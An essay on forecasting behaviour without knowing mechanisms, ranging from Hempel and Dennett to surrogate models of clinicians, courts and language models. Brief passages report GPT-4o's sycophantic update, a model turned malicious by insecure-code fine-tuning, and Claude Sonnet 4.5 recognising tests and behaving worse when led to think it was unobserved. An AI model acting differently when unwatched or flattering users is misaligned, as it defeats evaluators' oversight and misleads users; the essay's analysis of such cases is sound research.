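Conversely, people could predict eclipses without knowing what caused them. Babylonian astronomers noticed that eclipses recur after 223 lunar months, or about 18 years and 11 days, and used the cycle to forecast new ones. They did not need to know that the Moon was passing through the Earth's shadow, or why the Moon moves as it does, which Newton explained in 1687.

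Knowing the mechanism did add something, though, because someone who knows the orbits can calculate when a series of eclipses will end. Each cycle brings the Sun, the Earth and the Moon back to almost the same arrangement, but the small errors build up, and the series ends after 70 or more repetitions. Someone who had only seen it repeat would have expected it to continue.

In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), the philosopher Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim described an explanation as a deduction from general laws and facts about the particular case, which together imply that the event would happen. On their account, a prediction is the same deduction made before the event. Hempel later separated this into two claims: every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, and every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation.

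A prediction can be correct without explaining what it predicts. From the height of a flagpole and the angle of the Sun, one can deduce the length of the pole's shadow, and this also explains the shadow. One can equally well deduce the pole's height from the shadow and the Sun's angle, but nobody thinks the shadow explains why the pole is ten metres tall. Similarly, a sudden drop in a barometer's reading predicts a storm but doesn't explain it, because falling air pressure causes both. Hempel himself came to doubt the half of his thesis that treats predictions as explanations.

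A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, and may still predict the model's behavior from it. A good forecast from a model's internals therefore does not prove that anyone understands those internals.

Michael Scriven disputed Hempel's claim that an explanation of an event could also have been used to predict it. His example was paresis, a late form of syphilis that affects the brain. Only people with untreated syphilis get it, but most of them never do. When a patient develops paresis, the earlier syphilis seems to explain it, yet a doctor who knew about the syphilis would have predicted that the patient would avoid paresis. Hempel replied that the syphilis is only part of an explanation, and that a complete one would include what distinguishes the patients who develop paresis from the rest. This reply preserves his claim but means that complete explanations are rare. OpenAI's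 account of its sycophantic update is incomplete in the same way. The use of thumbs-up clicks in training may help explain what went wrong, but knowing about it would not by itself have enabled anyone to predict that this particular update would fail.

### When the policy changes

A barometer's forecasts are reliable only while nobody tampers with it, because forcing the needle up does not stop a storm. The economist Robert Lucas made a similar point about public policy in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), which remains the strongest case for learning the mechanism. Economists were using patterns in past data to forecast the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that the data came from people responding to the old policies, and that a new policy could change how they behaved.

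Suppose that unemployment, in per cent, follows this rule:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

While the central bank aims for 2% inflation, people expect 2%. In the data from those years, each extra point of inflation goes with half a point less unemployment. An economist who knows only this pattern might tell the government that a permanent 6% inflation rate would reduce unemployment to 3%. But people would come to expect 6%, the gap between actual and expected inflation would shrink to zero, and unemployment would return to 5%. An economist who knew the role of expectations would have predicted this. More data from the same years would not have helped the first economist, because expected inflation hardly moved in any of them.

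This works only if the economist has the right mechanism and the new policy doesn't change it. If the 5 or the 0.5 also changed, the forecast could be just as wrong, and the economist would probably be more confident in it. A fitted pattern can fail when policy changes, but it is unclear how often this matters in practice. When Neil Ericsson and John Irons searched the economics literature in 1995, they found almost no evidence that it did.

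AI companies retrain their models, rewrite their instructions and give them new tools all the time, and each of these counts as a change of policy. GPT-4o gave its thousands of clean answers before it was fine-tuned on insecure code, much as the economist's data came from the 2% years. Tests can also become part of the policy. If a company starts training its models to pass a test that it previously used only to check them, passing may no longer indicate good behaviour as reliably as it did before.

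### What researchers expect of interpretability

Amodei's 2026 argument builds on a stronger claim he made in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), that developers cannot "meaningfully predict" unintended harmful behaviour because they do not understand their models' internal mechanisms. The claim goes too far if it covers every kind of prediction, since OpenAI has used simulated deployments to forecast the rates of many kinds of misbehaviour without any account of the mechanism. The claim is more plausible for behaviour in situations that nobody has thought to simulate.

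Amodei said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming an "MRI for AI", a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models, within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed for it to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. A scan that found a tendency to deceive would be extremely useful, but it might not be enough to predict which requests would lead the model to deceive.

Hendrycks and Hiscott objected to the comparison with a scanner, replying that an MRI scan shows which regions of a brain are active but cannot trace a thought neuron by neuron. They described the returns from more than a decade of interpretability research as "roughly nonexistent" and argued for spending less on mechanistic interpretability.

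Neel Nanda's doubts carry particular weight because he helped found the field and works on it at Google DeepMind. Introducing a 2025 interview with him, Wiblin reported that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the project "probably dead" and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI models are thinking. Nanda still wants to look inside models, but *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, December 2025) describes how his team moved from trying to reverse-engineer them completely to work that it can check on today's models against a measurable task. This change is welcome for forecasters, because they can measure whether a prediction came true. Gao defends the older ambition, partly because future models will probably look very different from current ones and he wants knowledge that will still apply to them, though he concedes that full understanding might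 not be possible.

Potts defends interpretability against most of its critics, but he admits that he has no success story on safety. He gives the example of the sycophantic GPT-4o. As far as the public knows, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it without finding a circuit, and nobody had foreseen it by analysing the mechanism. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely on a massive amount of adversarial testing in the near term. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

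In 2026 Amodei gave a reason to think this had already begun. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognised some of Anthropic's pre-release tests as tests, and when researchers altered a test model's internals to make it believe nobody was evaluating it, its behaviour got worse. He claimed only that interpretability could "in principle" be used to deduce behaviour in untested situations, and he wanted it alongside better training, monitoring and legislation. Later that year, Barez and colleagues listed predicting behaviour among the aims of mechanistic interpretability, but said it was unclear whether current methods are suitable for the crucial failures that behavioural methods handle badly.

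## Predicting from goals and beliefs

People routinely predict one another's behavior without knowing how the brain produces it. Someone who learns that a colleague's train leaves at six expects her to leave the office before then. The prediction is based on what she wants (to get home) and what she believes (that the train will leave on time). The same method can be tried on AI models, and philosophers were applying it to machines half a century before ChatGPT.

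### One chess computer, three forecasts

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three approaches, which he called stances, that an opponent might use to predict a chess-playing computer's next move.

From the physical stance, the opponent would use the laws of physics to trace the electrical energy from the keyboard through every circuit until, on a machine of that period, type struck paper. Dennett called this a "pointless and herculean labor", though it would work in principle. Only the physical stance can predict a breakdown. An opponent who notices that the computer is standing in flood water can forecast that it will make no move.

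The design stance ignores the hardware. An opponent who has the machine's program can predict its move by following the instructions by hand, and the prediction will be correct as long as the machine works as designed. People take this stance toward an alarm clock when they expect it to ring at the set time, whatever is inside it.

By 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for their own designers to predict this way. An opponent is left with the intentional stance, which means treating the computer as a rational player and asking which move would be best, given the rules, the aim of winning and the information the computer has. This works only if the program is good at chess as well as in working order. If it handles knights badly, the forecast will go wrong in positions where knights matter.

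Language models are even harder to view from the design stance than those programs were, because nobody wrote the algorithm that training produced. A good mechanistic account would let forecasters take something like the design stance towards a trained model. Until they have such an account, the intentional stance is an obvious substitute.

### From goals to an act

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, set out the method in steps:

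1. Treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants if those beliefs are true.

For the second step, his rule of thumb was to assume that the agent believes every truth that matters to its interests and that it could have learned from its experience. A false belief needs a specific explanation, such as a lie from someone the agent trusts. The third step starts from basic desires, such as those for survival, food and comfort.

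A mouse that sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another believes that both are there. Mice want to eat and to avoid being eaten, so the mouse will go to the cheese. We can predict this without knowing how the mouse was trained or anything about its brain.

The method often yields a shortlist of plausible actions. A chess position may allow dozens of legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are worth considering. Dennett accepted that nobody can predict a stock trader's exact trades this way, though one might confidently predict that a particular trader won't buy utilities today.

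The forecaster starts by assuming that the person is rational, then assumes less rationality as mistakes come to light. The method gives no clear answer for people who deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs. Dennett thought that in such cases there may be no fact about exactly what the person believes. Whether or not he was right, the forecaster needs another method for such people.

### The lectern and the Martians

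Dennett raised an objection to his own view. The lectern in his lecture room could count as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. This belief and desire correctly predict that the lectern will stay where it is.

His answer was that the beliefs and desires add no predictive power. Everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and chose beliefs for it that fit. The baseline prediction, "it will not move", is right every time, so attributing desires to the lectern cannot improve on it. The same test applies to AI models. Someone who watches a model refuse dangerous requests and concludes that it "wants to be harmless" has so far only redescribed the refusals. The description becomes useful when it predicts something else, such as what the model will do with a harmful instruction hidden in a web page.

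The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested a case at the other extreme, in which Martians are such good physicists that they can predict every human movement from the particles involved. They don't need to attribute beliefs and desires to people, which raises the question of whether they miss anything by not doing so.

Dennett imagined a Martian and a human competing to predict what happens after Mrs Gardner answers the telephone. She says that the caller is coming home early, within the hour, with the boss, and asks for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within an hour with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian makes the same prediction, but has to calculate the whole journey, including the braking that prevents a collision at an intersection five miles away. The human's success without these calculations looks like magic to the Martian.

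The Martian does not see that the details could have been different. A stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors could have dialled with another finger or used other words, and the market would have responded the same way. The Martian could calculate each variation separately and find that the results agree, but still not see why.

This helps a forecaster because the prediction doesn't depend on the route. If roadworks closed the usual road, the human would still expect the car. A forecast from goals can therefore carry over to some unfamiliar situations, which weakens the claim that only knowledge of the mechanism makes this possible. But the human's forecast relies on knowing that Mrs Gardner's guests want dinner and what that involves, and it is less clear what a language model wants, or whether it wants anything.

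### Forecasting a stronger player

Forecasting from goals can work even when the decision-maker is cleverer than the forecaster. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky considered a game between Garry Kasparov, who had been the world's leading chess player, and an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky couldn't tell their styles apart, so in any position he would have guessed the same move for both players, the best one he himself could see. His belief that Kasparov was the better player affected only his forecast of who would win.

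He compared this to being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict any of the turns but is confident of reaching the airport.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, names this state of mind after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write the story of a human with amplified intelligence. The argument that the moves are unpredictable has three premises:

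1. An observer who could name the player's move in every position could make the same moves.
2. Anyone who made the same moves would play as well as the player.
3. The player plays better than the observer can.

The observer therefore cannot predict the player's move in every position. The forecast that the player will win depends instead on the observer knowing what the player is trying to do, and on the player being good enough to do it against this opponent.

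An observer can be confident that a player will win and still have almost no chance of predicting every move. Suppose the player makes 40 moves, and the observer can narrow each one to six equally likely options. The chance of guessing the whole sequence is (1/6)^40, or about one in 10^31, yet the same observer might reasonably give the player a 95% chance of winning.

Arbital uses an imaginary program to show that the second forecast doesn't come from the first. Take an observer's probabilities for the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. Now imagine "RandomBlue", which draws its moves at random from those very probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move is identical for both programs, but the observer expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move that seemed unlikely, the observer should suspect that it is better than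 it looks. From RandomBlue, the same move is probably a blunder. (An observer with unlimited computing power could work out where every sequence of moves leads, and would not need to be told which program was trying to win.)

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay correctly replied that there is nothing remarkable about being able to forecast a result but not the actions that produce it, since the same is true of a thermostat set to 20°C. Nobody can say when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room, but the temperature is easy to forecast. When a black box's actions vary and the result stays the same, that is evidence that something inside the box is controlling the result. But this evidence covers only the conditions in which the box has been observed, and a thermostat that has held 20°C all summer may not manage it in January.

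### Where the argument gives out

The argument about moves only rules out predicting *every* move. An observer might foresee 38 of a grandmaster's 40 moves and still lose because of the other two. The argument also assumes that the game is too complicated for perfect play. A perfect player of noughts and crosses is easy to predict, because people can play it perfectly too.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds the condition that the observer works without a machine. A reader of the page pointed out that someone with enough paper could do all of Deep Blue's calculations by hand. AI developers can similarly run their own model. The argument therefore applies only to what a person can foresee by thinking.

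The more hopeful half of the argument has limits that matter more for AI. One is that the forecaster must know the goal. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the smarter an AI is, the easier it is to predict that it will reach whatever destination it is steering towards. That may be true, but it is little help to a forecaster who doesn't know the destination. A passenger who thinks a friend is driving to the airport, when the friend is secretly driving to a surprise party, will confidently predict the wrong destination.

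Even if we know the goal, we can predict little about side effects. A passenger who knows only that the friend wants to get to the airport on time can reasonably predict that they will get there, but not that they will get there safely, since the friend may speed past a school. Most worries about capable AI agents are about side effects, because a developer who assigns a task already knows the intended outcome and wants to know what else will happen.

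A system can also be hard to predict without being clever. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that an AI less competent than people might still surprise them by searching among options they find difficult to think about. In that case the forecaster can't predict the AI's moves and can't be confident about the outcome either. The model that learned malice from insecure code is closer to this case than to Deep Blue, since nobody thinks it surprised its researchers by being smarter than they were.

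### Yampolskiy's impossibility claim

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy goes further and argues that no person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, defined as a system smarter than any person. He offers a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict the system's decisions, they could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition.

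This argument extends the chess argument beyond chess and establishes something similar. Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently" predict a system's specific actions, even if we know its final goals. He says explicitly that better-than-random forecasts remain possible, so the claim is only that nobody can foresee every step. *Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI*, which is sympathetic to the conclusion, describes the earlier arguments for it, including Yampolskiy's, as brief and rather informal.

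His paper gives examples of what could still be predicted. We understand chemistry well enough to expect that even an arbitrarily clever agent could not turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reactions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that we could predict much about a world run by superintelligences from the values of the people who build them, though this assumes that the builders succeed in passing on their values.

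The proof doesn't support Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability will forever make "100% safe AI" impossible, because a guarantee about all of a system's actions need not involve predicting any of them. A chess website that rejects illegal moves guarantees that a program will never play one there, however surprising its legal moves are. Likewise, one can prove that Langton's ant eventually leaves any finite area without predicting where it will be at step 9,000.

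He also cites Rice's theorem, under which no single method can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. The theorem does not rule out deciding this for one particular program. Perhaps nobody will ever manage it for a large AI model, but that claim would need a separate argument about such models.

### The same behaviour from opposite goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer cannot learn an agent's goal from its behaviour alone. They split an agent into a reward function, which scores each possible action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those scores into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts.

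Consider an agent that always chooses tea over coffee:

- It scores tea 1 and coffee 0, and always picks the highest score.
- It scores tea −1 and coffee 0, and always picks the lowest score.

The first perfectly maximises its goal, and the second perfectly minimises the opposite goal. They would behave identically however many drinks and cafés there were. Any goal fits any behaviour if the planner is allowed to ignore the goal and produce that behaviour.

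Preferring the simplest explanation of a decision-maker's behaviour is not enough to identify its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Negating both produces the same behaviour and adds only two minus signs to the program, so the opposite pair is about as simple. A planner that ignores its reward is simpler still, or about as simple, because describing it takes little more than describing the behaviour.

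They also argue, without proof, that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complicated than these. It would have to spell out every human bias, including why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation, so the observer can predict its behaviour perfectly until the agent itself changes. If further training replaced the tea drinker's planner with a perfect maximiser and left the scores unchanged, an agent that scored tea at 1 would keep drinking tea, but one that scored it at −1 would switch to coffee. An observer with a perfect record of the old behaviour could not tell which would happen, which is the same problem economists had with a new inflation policy.

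An engineer might call the second set of scores costs and say that both versions are the same agent, who likes tea. That seems fair for the tea drinker, but it relies on an understanding of what counts as liking something, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this understanding doesn't come from the behaviour. People do agree, much of the time, about what other people want. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about which goals are likely and what reasonable behaviour looks like.

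Dennett's method makes such an assumption, because the forecaster assigns the desires the system *ought* to have. He thought rival interpretations of a human being were practically negligible, which is plausible because the forecaster is also human and has the same basic needs. But nobody has comparable grounds for saying what a language model ought to want, apart from what its developers intended.

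### Do language models act as if they had beliefs?

Beliefs have turned out to be easier to test than goals. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026), Smolin and Wilder asked whether a single number, inferred from some of a model's answers, could predict its other answers. If so, it would be useful to describe the model as having a degree of belief, whatever is going on inside it.

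They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three areas:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, based on real American health survey data;
- whether a certain player in a game of Werewolf, in which players with secret roles try to unmask one another, is a werewolf;
- which of two versions of a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

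Each model answered 16 separate prompts for every case. Three asked for the likelihood of the event, either as a number, as a choice between five ranges, or on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these was a plain question, and the other 12 used three framings with four versions each. For example, a prompt might include an instruction to screen if the probability of disease was at least 20%, a bet that gained 4 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 if not, or a statement that missing a case was four times as bad as a needless test.

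These three prompts should all lead to the same decision. If the probability is p, the bet gains 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1 points on average, which is positive only when p is above 20%.

Smolin and Wilder represented the belief as a hidden number z between 0 and 1. They assumed that a higher z always makes a "yes" more likely, and that once z is known, the answers tell nothing more about one another. In the version of their formula that covers all three framings,

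logit(chance of yes) = α + β × (logit(z) − logit(threshold))

where logit(x) is the logarithm of x/(1 − x), and α and β are fitted to the data. With invented values of α = 0 and β = 3 and a threshold of 20%, a belief of 30% gives about an 83% chance of yes, and a belief of 10% gives about 8%. The larger β is, the more sharply the model switches from no to yes at the threshold.

The main test used a simpler formula, which the researchers fitted separately for each prompt on one set of cases. For each new case, they estimated z from the three likelihood answers alone and used it to predict all 13 held-out decisions. They also did the reverse, predicting the likelihood answers from the decisions.

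For highly capable models, the concordance index, a version of AUC that also works for answers with more than two options, was between 0.8 and 0.95. The predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers, compared with always guessing the average answer to that prompt. Less capable models scored much lower, and predictability broadly rose with general capability. A formula with two hidden numbers did no better, which supports the idea that one hidden number is enough.

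A harder test was closer to forecasting unfamiliar decisions. The researchers fitted the formula on two of the framings and predicted decisions in the third, did the same with subject areas, or changed both at once. For the most capable models, the AUC stayed close to 1, and the predictions still accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. For weaker models, accuracy was much lower than when the formula was fitted on the same kind of decision.

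The cleverer models were easier to predict because their decisions followed more consistently from their beliefs, whereas the chess argument might lead one to expect cleverer systems to be harder to predict. The forecaster did not have to match the models' judgement about kidney disease, since their other answers showed what that judgement was.

The weaker models were inconsistent in a particular way. Many needed to be more confident before they would say yes to a bet than to the equivalent instruction about probabilities. Such effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, whose decisions came closest to the thresholds in its instructions. For the best models, a single stated probability also provided over 90% of the predictive performance, above chance, that the researchers got from using all the other answers. (Whether models can also say what they would *do* is a separate question.)

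The study mainly tests one half of Dennett's method, inferring beliefs. In 12 of the 13 decisions, the prompt supplied the goal by stating the threshold, the payoffs or the costs. The researchers therefore rarely had to infer what the model wanted, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed cannot be determined from behaviour. The models also had no evident reason to misreport their beliefs. Every decision was a single choice about one uncertain fact, so the figures may not carry over to an agent that works on a task for hours.

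A model's beliefs can also change as it reasons. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason through 30 cases in each area. For every case they sampled five pieces of reasoning, then asked for a probability five times after each. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Answers usually helped predict decisions made after a different piece of reasoning, but they generally predicted decisions made after the same piece better, sometimes by a wide margin. A forecaster who asks one copy of a model what it believes may therefore be somewhat wrong about another copy given the same patient.

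## Statistical models of people, courts and AI systems

Forecasting from goals requires guessing what the decision-maker wants, but a forecaster can avoid this by using a surrogate model. The forecaster fits a simple model to the decision-maker's record and uses it to predict further decisions, without claiming that it copies the process behind them. An enormous number of rules fit the bail judge's record, so the forecaster chooses a simple kind of rule beforehand and uses the record only to fill in the details. The forecast is only as good as that choice, and it holds only while the decision-maker keeps behaving roughly according to the rule.

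### A formula for a clinician

Clinical psychologists in the 1950s often judged patients from sheets of test scores, and few of them believed that simple arithmetic could describe how they did it. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, tried a weighted sum:

judgment = constant + w₁ × first score + w₂ × second score + …

Suppose a clinician rates how ill four patients are, from 0 to 10, using two test scores:

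| First score | Second score | Clinician's rating | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 8 | 7.5 |

When the first score rises from 2 to 6, the average rating rises from 3.5 to 6.5, or 0.75 per point. The same rise in the second score takes the average from 4 to 6, or 0.5 per point. The best-fitting formula is therefore 0.75 × first score + 0.5 × second score, with a constant of zero. For a new patient with scores of 5 and 3, it predicts a rating of 5.25.

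The formula's predictions are each off by half a point. They are too low for the two patients whose scores agreed and too high for the other two. This pattern could reflect a real habit of the clinician's or just a little carelessness, and four patients are too few to tell which. A weighted sum can't represent such a habit, because it gives each score the same weight whatever the other score is.

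Weighted sums predicted the ratings of Hoffman's real judges surprisingly well. One judge rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information about each, and the formula's predictions correlated 0.95 with the ratings. When the same judge rated the same people again some days later, the two sets of ratings correlated only 0.88. For a second judge, the formula's correlation was 0.83, and about 18% of the variation remained unexplained after allowing for that judge's inconsistency.

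One psychologist, known only as D, described in detail how he judged sociability. He said that some scores mattered only when they were extreme, and others only in pairs. Hoffman built these features into a more complicated formula, which correlated 0.88 with D's judgments, while the plain weighted sum correlated 0.91. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, but admitted that this was a reckless conclusion to draw from one psychologist.

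Hoffman recognized that a formula can fit a judge's ratings without describing how the judge produced them. For example, adding two positive scores gives the same result as squaring each, adding the squares and twice their product, and taking the square root. No record of the judge's ratings could show which method the judge used, if either. Hoffman therefore called his formulas "paramorphic", a term from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite have the same chemical formula but different crystal structures, so the formula alone is not enough to identify the mineral.

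### Predicting the clinician and predicting the patient

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) found that formulas imitating clinicians diagnosed patients more accurately than the clinicians did. He used the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had each rated 861 psychiatric patients on a scale from least to most psychotic. The psychologists saw only each patient's profile of 11 scores from a questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. The patients had already been diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis, so Goldberg could check the answers.

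Goldberg fitted a weighted sum to each clinician's ratings without using the diagnoses. For 25 of the 29 clinicians, the model agreed with the diagnoses better than the clinician did. The margin was small, with an average correlation of 0.31 for the models and 0.28 for the clinicians. When Goldberg built each model from only a tenth of the patients and compared it with the clinician on the rest, the model was still more accurate 72% of the time.

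The explanation is that clinicians get tired, bored and distracted, and a formula doesn't. Goldberg made this exact with an equation from earlier work on judgment:

clinician's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

model's accuracy = G × Rₑ

Here Rₑ measures how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis (0.46), and Rₛ measures how well a weighted sum predicts the clinician's judgment (about 0.77). G measures how closely those two sums agree (0.68). C measures how well the clinician's departures from the second sum match the part of the diagnosis that the scores don't predict linearly (0.08).

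The model scores 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The clinician's first term is 0.31 × 0.77, or 0.24, and the departures from the model add about 0.05, for a total of about 0.29. So the clinicians had some valid hunches that the formula left out, but their other departures from it reduced their accuracy by more than those hunches raised it.

The equation also shows that the model should do worse than the clinician when the clinician's departures from it are valuable. In one group of 181 patients, C rose to 0.19, and the typical clinician outperformed the model, 0.20 to 0.13. Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians removed most of the inconsistency without any formula, and the model of that average did slightly worse than the average itself (0.33 against 0.35).

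A simple formula chosen using the real diagnoses reached 0.44, so a model of the clinician is not the best place to stop if the goal is correct diagnoses. Predicting what a particular clinician will say also requires accounting for the clinician's mistakes. *The weighing of pathological and non-pathological information in clinical judgment* (Ganzach, 2000) found that the clinicians in this same dataset gave too much weight to signs of illness compared with signs of health. A formula for the real diagnoses would leave out this bias, so it would predict the patient's condition more accurately but the clinician's judgment less accurately.

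Even the success of the weighted sums is weak evidence of how the clinicians thought. In *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, a later reanalysis of these judgments, formulas that also included the scatter of a patient's scores fitted better than the plain sum. The exact weights can also matter very little. Dawes (1979), in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, gave equal weight to graduate applicants' test scores, grades and the selectivity of their colleges. The equally weighted sum correlated 0.48 with later faculty ratings of the students, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's own judgments.

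All of these formulas assume that their inputs include the factors that matter, and that each input affects the decision in a consistent direction. They should fail when a decisive factor is missing. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts a man's weekly trip to the cinema very well until the week he breaks his leg.

### Six facts about a Supreme Court case

Judges publish long explanations of their decisions, and a surrogate can ignore every word. Ruger and colleagues (2004), in *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project*, compared a statistical model with legal specialists on the US Supreme Court's 2002 term, collecting all forecasts before the justices heard oral argument in each case. The model used six facts, which Martin, Quinn and colleagues (2004), in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*, list:

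- the appeals court that the case came from;
- the area of law;
- the type of petitioner, such as an employer or the federal government;
- the type of respondent;
- whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative;
- whether the petitioner argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional.

The researchers fitted decision trees, which are short sequences of questions with a forecast at the end of each branch, to the 628 cases that the same nine justices had already decided together. They compared the trees' forecasts with those of 83 experts, who could read anything they liked. Of these experts, 38 had clerked for Supreme Court justices.

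The model predicted 75% of the 68 outcomes correctly, and the experts 59.1%. The experts were slightly better at predicting individual justices' votes, with 67.9% correct to the model's 66.7%. The model could still do better on outcomes because it was much better at predicting the vote of Sandra Day O'Connor, which often decided the case. The experts did worst on her votes and best on those of the most liberal and most conservative justices.

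Neither figure is very informative without a baseline. The Court usually takes a case in order to overturn the ruling below, and over the 35 terms to 2015 it overturned about 63% of the rulings it reviewed. Always predicting a reversal would have matched or beaten the experts' accuracy in a typical term and come close to the model's.

The six facts can miss differences that affect a justice's vote, as two affirmative action cases show. One challenged the use of race in undergraduate admissions at the University of Michigan, and the other challenged it at the university's law school. The cases were identical on all six facts, so O'Connor's tree had to forecast the same vote in both, which was to reverse. She voted to reverse in the undergraduate case but not in the law school one. More past cases could not have fixed this, since no tree built on those facts can separate the two. The experts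 also did better on narrow procedural questions, where the wording of a statute can decide the case. In *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete*, all three experts correctly forecast a unanimous decision to affirm, while the model predicted a 5–4 reversal.

Martin and colleagues warn against interpreting the trees causally. O'Connor tended to affirm conservative rulings from the Second Circuit, an appeals court based in New York, but presumably she did not care which court they came from. The researchers suspect that the pattern arose from the way the Supreme Court selects its cases. If so, a change in that selection could make the forecast less accurate even if O'Connor did not change.

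The 2002 model worked only for those nine justices. Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017), in *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, wanted a model that would still work after justices retired. They averaged the forecasts of many decision trees, added features such as how often each justice had voted to reverse, and updated the model every term. They tested it on the Court's decisions from 1816 to 2015, using only information available before each decision. It correctly predicted 70.2% of about 28,000 outcomes and 71.9% of more than 240,000 votes.

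Their toughest baseline guessed whatever outcome had been most common over the previous ten terms, and got 67.5% of outcomes right. The model, with two centuries of data and some 1,500 columns of features, beat it by less than three percentage points. This comparison is a little unfair to the model, since the researchers had chosen the ten-term window with hindsight, and over the last century its lead was nearly five points. But in the most recent years, under Chief Justice John Roberts, the model's advantage over the simple rules shrank, and the researchers could not tell whether the Court itself had changed. Anyone using such a model has to decide how much of the past still applies, and cannot do so from past data alone.

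### Centaur

A weighted sum or a decision tree models one kind of decision. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to build a single model to predict almost any human choice that can be described in words. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments as text, including 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 participants, and fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict each choice. They called the resulting model Centaur.

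Centaur's score is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the choice the participant then made. Lower scores are better, and giving each of two options a 50% probability scores 0.69. On participants whose data was not used in training, Centaur scored 0.44 and the original Llama scored 0.58. Specialised models from psychology, each designed for a particular type of experiment, averaged 0.56. Centaur therefore typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. It scored better than they did in all but one of the experiments compared.

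New participants in an old experiment are familiar inputs, so the researchers also moved step by step towards unfamiliar ones:

- *A new story.* The training data included a game about spaceships searching for treasure. In a version about magic carpets, Centaur scored 0.51 and the specialised model 0.61.
- *A new structure.* Centaur had seen people choose between two slot machines with unknown payouts, and among more than three, but never among exactly three. It scored 0.42 there. The specialised model, fitted to the two-machine game, scored 0.98, which is not far from guessing (1.10).
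- *A new subject.* On questions in logical reasoning, which the researchers had left out of training altogether, Centaur scored 1.65 and the original Llama 1.92. No specialised model was available for comparison.

These results are impressive for a surrogate, but researchers disagree about whether they bring anyone closer to understanding the mind, as Binz and colleagues hope. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur proposes no mechanism and so cannot lead to a theory of cognition. Theories are useful partly because they rule things out. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, but Centaur could learn to predict such people just as easily if the data contained them.

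Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, add that the model lacks the basic limits of human minds and behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. Critics cited in *Science* (2025) point out that it recalls far more digits than people do and produces superhuman reaction times. These last two errors are wrong predictions, so they should worry even a forecaster with no interest in theory.

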